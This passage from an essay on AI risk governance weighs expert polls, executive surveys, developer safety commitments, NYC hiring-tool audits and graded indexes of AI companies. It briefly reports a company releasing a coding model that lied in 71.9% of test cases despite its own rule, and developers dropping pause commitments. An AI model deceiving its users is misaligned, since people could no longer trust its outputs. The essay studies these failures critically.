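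The economists' panel has also done more than the AI panel to prevent misreadings. Its members usually see draft questions in advance and can point out problems with the wording. Since September 2022, the Clark Center has used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", and its *US Economic Experts Panel* defines both. "Measurable" means that the direction of the effect is clear, although experts might differ about whether it is substantial. A similar definition of "sufficiently" would have helped the AI panel.

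### Trying to score the EU AI Act statement

Experts whose past judgments have proved right deserve more weight, but only judgments that can be checked count toward that record. The AI panel's best candidate for checking is the 2024 statement that organizations would be ready for the EU AI Act's requirements as these took effect over the following 12 months. Enough time has passed to try comparing the panelists' answers with what happened.

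The Act came into force on August 1, 2024. Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, applied from February 2, 2025, as did a duty to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Rules for makers of general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025. Most requirements for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed them (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), by the journalist Jordan Mills, gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in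 2028.

Whether the statement was true depends on how one reads it:

| Reading | What organizations had to be ready for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements due within 12 months of the poll | Bans and staff knowledge | Probably true for the bans, unknown for staff knowledge |
| Requirements due about 12 months after the Act came into force | The same, plus the rules for general-purpose models | Also unknown, though the added rules affect few companies |
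| All the Act's requirements | High-risk systems as well | Not yet testable, because the deadlines are in 2027 and 2028 |

Most organizations had never used AI for social scoring or anything else on the banned list, so they were ready for the bans without doing anything. Their readiness for the duty on staff knowledge is harder to judge. The Act required a "sufficient level of AI literacy", and the word "sufficient" had also caused trouble in the panel's statement. There also doesn't seem to be a public count of how many organizations complied. So on a literal reading, the 20% who agreed may have been closer to the truth than the 47% who disagreed, but nobody can score either group.

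The postponement is only weak evidence that organizations weren't ready, though panelists who disagreed, such as Rainer Hoffmann of EnBW, could cite it. The postponed requirements were never due within 12 months, and lawmakers had other reasons to delay them. According to Raposo, supporters of the package spoke of simplification and European competitiveness. Raposo concludes that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time," and thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

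Some of the panelists' comments are easier to check than their votes. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere told MIT Sloan Management Review that "the six-month timeline for high-risk product compliance" would be a challenge, but the six-month deadline was for banned systems, as Idoia Salazar correctly explained in the same article. Richard Benjamins thought that organizations needed at least about two years to prepare and that many would struggle. The deadline for high-risk systems was then postponed, so nobody will find out how many would have met the original one. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed that working out what the Act means in practice would take most of a decade, which can't be confirmed for years.

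The organizers could have asked panelists for the probability that, by February 2, 2025, at least half of the EU companies with 250 or more employees that use AI would have trained their staff to use it. A survey of companies could then have shown whether this had happened, and the organizers could have scored each panelist's forecast. Most adequacy statements are even harder to score than the one on the AI Act because they have no deadline. Even a serious accident wouldn't prove that organizations were failing to expand risk management "sufficiently", since well-managed companies also have accidents.

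### How forecasts about AI have fared

Experts can make scorable predictions about AI when asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. They gave forecasts for 2030, including growth in the US economy and the share of people in the labor force, and the researchers will be able to check those forecasts that year. The economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, and the other groups gave between 55% and 62%. All four groups could read the same news, so their agreement doesn't amount to four independent confirmations.

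Many older forecasts have been tested. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

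Some of the misses were large. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in a later wave of its 2023 survey. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most, but in 2025 he gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

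Most of the forecasters were wrong in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts would not have helped much. If their errors had been independent, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low, and the average would have been fairly accurate. Todd attributes his own error partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and others may have had the same doubt.

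There were exceptions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress they had helped write. Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, or about 75% after they added data up to July 2026. The results in Todd's comparison also aren't entirely separate tests, because nearly all of them depended on how fast AI would improve. A forecaster who got that wrong was likely to miss several at once.

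Someone who forecasts such questions well may not be a good judge of safety practice. A person predicting a test score can study years of published results and will soon learn the outcome. Judging safety practice requires knowing what happens inside companies and having a standard for what is good enough, and a good forecasting record doesn't provide either.

Todd describes a case in which people who misjudged the technology still judged fairly well how quickly organizations would change. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment, which depend on the pace of that change.

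The forecasting errors could still matter for the 2024 statement on risk management, which compares what organizations were doing with what the risks required. If panelists also underestimated how quickly AI would improve, they may have underestimated how much risk management organizations would need, and perhaps more than 62% should have disagreed. But they could also have underestimated how quickly organizations would respond, which would make the result too critical of organizations.

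## What organizations say about themselves and what they do

Executives can say what their own company does about AI risk, while most panelists can only guess. Executives' answers are often more favorable than the panel's, as they were in White & Case's survey, but they still only show stated adequacy. Revealed adequacy depends on whether the company's controls exist, whether staff use them, and whether they prevent enough harm.

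### Why the two come apart

The retailer's managers are supposed to approve every chatbot update before launch. If its chief executive tells a survey that the chatbot is under control, that answer could be wrong in the four ways shown in the table.

| Cause | What happens at the retailer | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The marketing team runs a second chatbot that the chief executive has never heard of | A search for every AI system in use |
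| Flattery | The chief executive knows that managers skip approvals but wants the company to look good | An anonymous survey |
| A policy for show | The retailer wrote the policy because investors expected one, and nobody meant managers to follow it | Asking whether a manager has ever rejected an update |
| A sincere policy that fails under pressure | Managers usually check updates, but in the weeks before Christmas they sign after the launch | Comparing approval dates with launch dates |

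These causes need different remedies. A promise of anonymity might make the chief executive more honest, but it wouldn't reveal the second chatbot. More time before launches would help managers who want to check updates, but not those who were never supposed to.

Sociology has a well-known explanation for policies that exist for show. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Organizations then keep the structures separate from daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. Inspections would expose the separation, so organizations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

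A responsible AI program could easily become such a structure, because outsiders can read a company's AI principles but can't see whether anyone tested a model. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that critics call the gap between principles and practice "ethics washing" when companies promote an ethical image for their reputation. It adds that the problem lies in failing to turn principles into regular practice, not in publishing them.

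*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) questions whether the idea of a gap is helpful. It argues that people's understanding of responsible action develops as they work, so practice doesn't simply succeed or fail at matching a fixed principle. Even organizations strongly committed to a social purpose can disagree about what responsibility requires. If so, some apparent hypocrisy is the same disagreement over standards that divided the panelists.

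### What executives report

In 2021, BCG compared executives' general claims with their more specific answers. It surveyed senior executives at 1,034 organizations that used AI and had at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. When asked about their responsible AI program, 35% said they had fully implemented it, 52% said they had partially implemented it, 11% said they had only defined principles, and 2% said they had made no progress.

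The same executives answered 21 questions on seven subjects, including fairness, safety and data governance. BCG grouped organizations with similar answers and labeled the groups lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). BCG (2021) reported that, by this measure, 55% of respondents had overestimated the maturity of their program, including 54% of those that claimed full implementation.

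BCG didn't inspect any of these programs, so the 55% measures how often an executive's general claim was rosier than their own specific answers. Someone trying to flatter the company would probably have done so on all 21 questions, so the mismatch looks more like the result of a loose idea of what "fully implemented" means. The true gap was larger if some executives also exaggerated their specific answers, and smaller if some answered "no" because they didn't know what other departments were doing.

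The result also depends on how the four descriptions match the four stages. If they match in order, a "developing" company that called itself "partially implemented" counted as overestimating, although both labels could be fair. The gap at the top is harder to explain this way, since 35% claimed full implementation but only 21% were "leading".

BCG reports that in its 2022 survey with MIT Sloan Management Review, 84% of respondents thought that responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, but only 25% had comprehensive programs. The 84% is about what companies should do, so these executives were admitting that their companies fell short rather than overstating what they did. Responsible AI was on the agenda at 74% of the companies that BCG classed as leaders and 46% of the rest, or about half of all companies.

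Even the 25% figure depends on which question was asked. In the same survey, 52% had a responsible AI program, and 79% of those said its implementation was limited in scale and scope. That leaves only 11% of all respondents with a program that wasn't limited. In a separate survey in Africa, 69% agreed their organizations were prepared for new AI requirements, but 55% said their responsible AI efforts had been under way for a year or less. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 24% felt prepared after a year or less of work.

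The contrast between policy and control is greatest in a September 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY. EY (2026) concluded that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. Of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy. But 26% said it couldn't detect unauthorized AI agents in its own systems, 47% said it had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, and 36% said it had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

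Only 2% lacked a policy, so at least 24% had one but couldn't detect unauthorized agents, and at least 45% had one but had bypassed their governance. Decoupling would produce this pattern, but so would companies sincerely adopting policies before they had the means to enforce them. A company can write a policy in weeks, but it may need new tools to find every agent in its systems. About half of the companies that were piloting or using agents hadn't updated their governance to cover those agents.

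The 47% figure could overstate or understate the problem. A company that bypassed its rules once counts the same as one that does so every week. But *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes these as decision-makers who *know* of a bypass, and others may not have heard about bypasses at their own companies. Similarly, some of the companies that didn't admit to missing unauthorized agents may have wrongly thought they could find them.

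EY sells assurance (independent checks) and risk consulting, so it benefits if companies doubt their controls. It also chose what the survey asked and what to emphasize. Jackson and McLain (2026), in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, present the survey as a guide to "closing the confidence gap", and McLain helps lead EY's assurance work on AI in the Americas. Of the organizations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, a result that suits EY particularly well. Neely, who also advises companies on AI governance, reports that the reviews changed decisions about deployment, so at least some of the problems probably mattered.

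Another of its polls shows why the choice of question matters. EY (2026) reported in March that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting of AI. Even a sensible manager might reject *exhaustive* vetting, for the same reason that the retailer might reject a second system to check every answer. The poll also found that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight, which is more worrying because it is about what organizations do.

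In general, fewer organizations report having AI controls when the survey question is more demanding. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a later survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, which asked about monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of an organization's AI agents. Only 6% reported having all three, although 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions.

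| Survey | What respondents said their organization had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| White & Case, 2025 | Controls to monitor AI | 79% |
| BCG, 2021 | A fully implemented responsible AI program | 35% |
| BCG, 2022 | A comprehensive responsible AI program | 25% |
| EY, December 2026 | Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all AI agents | 6% |

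The surveys covered different organizations in different years, so the questions alone don't explain the differences. But someone could quote the first row as evidence that companies manage AI risk well, or the last as evidence that they don't.

Executives can also sound gloomy when a question is worded to prompt it. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Nearly anyone could say their controls "need to work better", including people whose controls are already good.

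### What AI developers promised and did

Public promises are easier to check than survey answers, because anyone can compare them with what a company does later. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models and protecting them from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

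The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The commitment with the lowest scores was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes work out at 17%.)

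A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and except on public reporting, they hadn't promised to publish what they did. Scores can also be too high. Companies received points for marking AI-generated audio and images even if they didn't make models that produce them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it had a partnership with the nonprofit Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. All the evidence came from the companies themselves, so the study compares general promises with more detailed statements. Those statements are closer to conduct than survey answers are, but the researchers didn't inspect what the companies did.

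Some promises are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so. Publishing a framework also proves little about whether a company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks of compliance remain limited.

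Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the changes. Across the eight revisions with such an account, companies did not identify 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they gave no indication at all. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the numerical example from one of its risk thresholds, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

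Zhu used the results to test decoupling against structural secrecy, an explanation that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Structural secrecy means that no part of a specialized organization can see everything the others do. This could lead a company to omit changes from its account by accident, but only decoupling predicts that it would omit more of the unfavorable ones. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one, which favors decoupling. But Zhu points out that the writers may just have been more enthusiastic about new safeguards, rather than hiding anything.

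Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. But the companies also added 173 commitments, and counting those as improvements would lower that share to about 48%. One weakness of the coding is that Claude models did much of it, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu was also the only human who checked the results.

In several cases, companies seem to have adopted policies sincerely and then failed to follow them under pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes some found by the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued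 that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding.

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause development if a model became dangerous and the company couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. In February 2026, the company dropped the commitment to pause. Dropping a commitment narrows the gap between what a company promises and what it does without making the company any safer, so that gap can't be the only measure of revealed adequacy.

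### When outsiders check a self-score

US defense contractors offer a better test than the executive surveys or the studies of AI developers, neither of which lets an outsider check a company's score against its actual systems. Contractors that handle certain sensitive information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since late 2020, the Department of Defense has required them to file a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it doesn't meet. The lowest possible score is −203. Most of these scores have been self-assessments.

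In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. According to the US Department of Justice, the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The original score could have been an honest mistake, but ignorance can't explain why the company took 11 months to correct it after the consultant's warning.

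The Justice Department pursues the worst cases, so this case doesn't show how far a typical contractor overstates its score. But in 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they also didn't consistently use required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords. In November 2025, the department began phasing in a certification program that will require outside assessments of many contractors.

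It is hard to say whether executives overstate AI risk management more or less than the contractors did. Contractors had a definite list of requirements and could face penalties for false scores, while an executive in a survey can decide what "comprehensive" means and risks nothing by exaggerating. But a contractor might lose business over a low score, and an anonymous executive has much less to gain from a high one.

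### Rating oneself and rating others

Panelists judge other people's organizations, so their bias could go in the opposite direction. Many studies have found that people rate themselves above average. In the best-known example, the psychologist Ola Svenson reported in 1981 that 93% of a group of American drivers considered themselves more skillful than the group's median driver, though at most half could have been. If panelists see their own organizations this way, they may underrate others.

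Executives and outsiders also see different evidence. An executive knows about the company's plans, its new staff and the problems it prevented. Outsiders hear mainly about failures, because a chatbot that gives correct refunds doesn't make the news. This could partly explain why executives in EY (2025) were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible AI principles. The difference alone doesn't show which group was right.

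But in 1999, the psychologist Justin Kruger found that people tend to rate themselves below average at things most people find hard, such as juggling. They notice their own difficulties and forget that others have them too. AI risk management is new and difficult, so some panelists might give other organizations too much credit.

One way to look for the bias is to compare panelists who work for companies with those who don't. If panelists were harsh because they compared other companies with their own, those from companies should have been the most critical. In a selection of 13 published answers to the 2024 statement on risk management, four of the six panelists from companies disagreed and two chose the midpoint, while six of the seven from universities and nonprofits disagreed. The selection is tiny, and academics can look down on companies too, but it gives no sign that company staff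 were harsher.

The executive surveys are better evidence because executives had reason to make their own organizations look good, so their admissions count for more than the same criticism from an outsider. Only 25% reported comprehensive programs in the 2022 survey, and when asked for details in 2021, only 21% gave answers that put them in the leading group. If the panel was pessimistic only because it judged others too harshly, most executives should have reported strong programs. The surveys don't prove that risk management was inadequate, since a company may not need a comprehensive program, but they make it unlikely that bias against others explains most of the 62%.

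The organizers could test for the bias by asking panelists to rate both their own organization and a typical one of the same size and industry. A higher rating for their own wouldn't alone be enough to show bias, because an organization that employs a panelist may be better than most. An outsider would also need to examine some of the organizations and compare the results with both ratings.

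## What audits and graded assessments find

Panelists and executives can both be wrong about AI risk management without anyone noticing, because nobody checks their answers against what organizations do. In an audit, the auditor compares a named organization's practices with written criteria, using records or test results the auditor has checked, and reports findings the organization can contest. If an auditor reports that the retailer launched six chatbot updates without a manager's approval, the retailer can contest the finding by producing the six approvals, if they exist.

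### Existence, design and operation

Auditors can ask whether a control exists, whether it is well designed, and whether it works in practice. The table shows how these questions apply to the retailer's rule that a manager must approve every update before launch.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Why the retailer could pass and still have a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a rule? | The written policy | Managers ignore it |
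| Design | Would the rule stop bad updates if managers followed it? | What managers see before they sign | Managers are too busy to follow it |
| Operation | Did managers follow it? | Approval and launch dates | The auditor's sample missed the exceptions |

A rule can be followed perfectly and still be badly designed. If managers must sign a form for each update but see only its name and not its test results, they can sign every form on time without stopping any bad updates.

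Auditors usually test operation on a sample. Suppose managers signed 10% of a large number of updates late, and an auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one late signature is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If managers signed only 2% late, the chance falls to about 40%. A sample of 25 with no late signatures is therefore good evidence that late signing is uncommon, but poor evidence that it never happens.

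Most of the executive surveys recorded only whether governance measures existed. For example, the 98% of companies that told EY they had a formal AI governance policy were reporting only that a document existed.

### New York City's hiring law

Some of the best public evidence on AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

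The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

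About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice about the tool.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to post anything, so we can't conclude that 95% broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If two employers use identical software, it's possible that only one needs an audit, because the other gives the score less weight. The rate of compliance with the duty to post an audit would be 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, but 45% if it covered only 40 of them, including the 18 that posted one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no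 audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Some employers may have commissioned an audit and then withheld it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with bad results therefore has a reason to keep them private, and published audits may show better results than unpublished ones.

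Even the published audits are less reassuring than they first appear. Wright and colleagues collected 13 reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. The earlier collection had about 15 low ratios, an average of slightly more than one per report.

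Missing data could hide more low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if none of them advanced (45 of 120 women) and 1.08 if they all did (65 of 120).

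Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. If every missing applicant belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

### How much depends on the examiner

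The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The agency reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

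The two reviews differed mainly in how thorough they were. DLA Piper reports that the agency neither used its formal workbook for judging possible violations nor consulted the city's technology office in these reviews, though it could have done both. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state's auditors raised problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results.

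The 17 potential problems could involve at most 17 of the 32 companies, and fewer if some companies had several, so the count doesn't give the share of companies at fault. The 32 were also unusual because the agency took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published bias audits. The lists left out companies that used a covered tool but posted nothing, and those companies are probably less careful about the law.

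The Comptroller's staff also tested whether complaints reached the agency. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report that one operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few, but with so many calls misrouted, the low number is not evidence that employers were complying.

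The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential violations that the state's auditors had identified, so it remains unclear how many were real. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers, so both firms have a commercial reason to emphasize the risk of tougher enforcement. Still, the agency accepted most of the recommendations, which suggests that the criticism had substance.

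This disagreement is easier to resolve than one between two panelists. Both sides use the same documents and legal requirements, so a third examiner could decide each of the 17 items.

Auditors can also return to see what has changed. In August 2026, the Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, reported that the city had only partially implemented his office's 2023 recommendations about the government's own use of AI, according to McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Enforcement may be changing too. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the consumer and worker agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and noted that the agency's funding and staff had grown.

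### A panel that grades named companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) falls between a poll and an audit. Like the magazine's panel, it relies on experts the organizers chose. But its seven reviewers grade nine named AI developers using a file of evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release.

The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, mainly from public documents, and also sent each company 35 questions. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Reviewers gave a letter grade in each domain they assessed and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0, averaged them within each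 domain, and then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The evidence file makes these grades much more useful than the percentage of experts who disagree. A reader can learn, for example, that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that outside testers finished their work on one of its models only after staff had been using it widely. The reviewers also found that none of the nine companies had tested the assessed models in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

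Some findings distinguish a company's policy from its practice. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A survey question about whether Meta had a whistleblowing policy would have missed this.

Readers can check many of the findings themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that large developers had weakened key commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development, which readers can check by comparing the old and new versions of their policies. The file also covers US allegations that leading Chinese developers have military ties, and denials from Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

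But the index is not a full audit, because nobody inspected the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess things companies rarely disclose, such as how much they spend on securing model weights.

The choice of indicators also affects the grades. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI's from C to C+. Readers might drop the domain or give it more weight, depending on how seriously they take extreme risks. A few indicators reward cooperation or policy positions more than safety practice. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questions and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until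 scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Small differences in judgment can also change a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the index lists it as a C+. If one reviewer had given OpenAI a B instead of a C in a single domain, its overall grade would probably have gone up. Readers know what evidence the reviewers used but can't see how much they disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The magazine's articles name many panel members and report their answers, but don't show what evidence they used.

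Six of the seven reviewers are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. None works for an auditor, an insurer or an AI developer. The institute excluded people with conflicts of interest, which should keep out anyone who would profit from a good grade, but the panel still includes people who have publicly warned about AI for years, such as David Krueger, who initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction. A harsh panel could lower every company's score, but harshness is less likely to explain why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral.

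The companies that answered the questions averaged 1.83 and the others 0.58. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to give credit for. xAI declined to answer for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F, which could be partly because it didn't answer. The institute had also added indicators on major incidents and military use since the previous edition, so changes in grades don't only reflect changes at the companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous edition came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies, five of which took part in the survey.

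### Scoring frameworks and disclosure

Another way to limit the reviewers' discretion is to split the assessment into many small questions. Stelling and colleagues, who found many of the developers' commitments too vague to check, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). They published a quotation or reason for each of the 780 scores.

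The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the researchers call their standard aspirational. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. It might be more realistic to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

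The scores also provide newer evidence on two practices from the 2023 survey, in which experts tended to agree that AI developers should have a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, but the median score was 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit. The Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, but the two sets of results still look quite different.

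| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Safety Index) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

A score of 34% would normally be a fail at school, but the index's reviewers gave Anthropic a B-. This is probably mainly because the two groups had different standards for a good score, though some companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments. The order of the companies is more consistent, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Stelling and colleagues marked down discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which are more common in Google DeepMind's framework than in Meta's. The project AI Lab Watch, which also assessed research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

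Cohere's framework excludes some risks, including AI that copies itself, on the grounds that research on their likelihood is still immature. Stelling and colleagues count such exclusions as gaps unless the justification is good enough. Cohere's low score therefore reflects both missing detail and a disagreement about which risks deserve attention.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average score was 40, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Such an average can fall because companies disclose less, but also because companies are added or the questions get harder.

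xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out. That leaves outsiders with no way to judge their risk management. But a high score is no guarantee of safety, because a company could publish a full and honest account of poor controls.

Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports for the transparency index, and the index team compiled the other six, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that declines to take part in one assessment may still take part in others. Anthropic was one of the six, but it answered questions from the institute behind the Safety Index and came first in that index.

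### Why a clean audit can mislead

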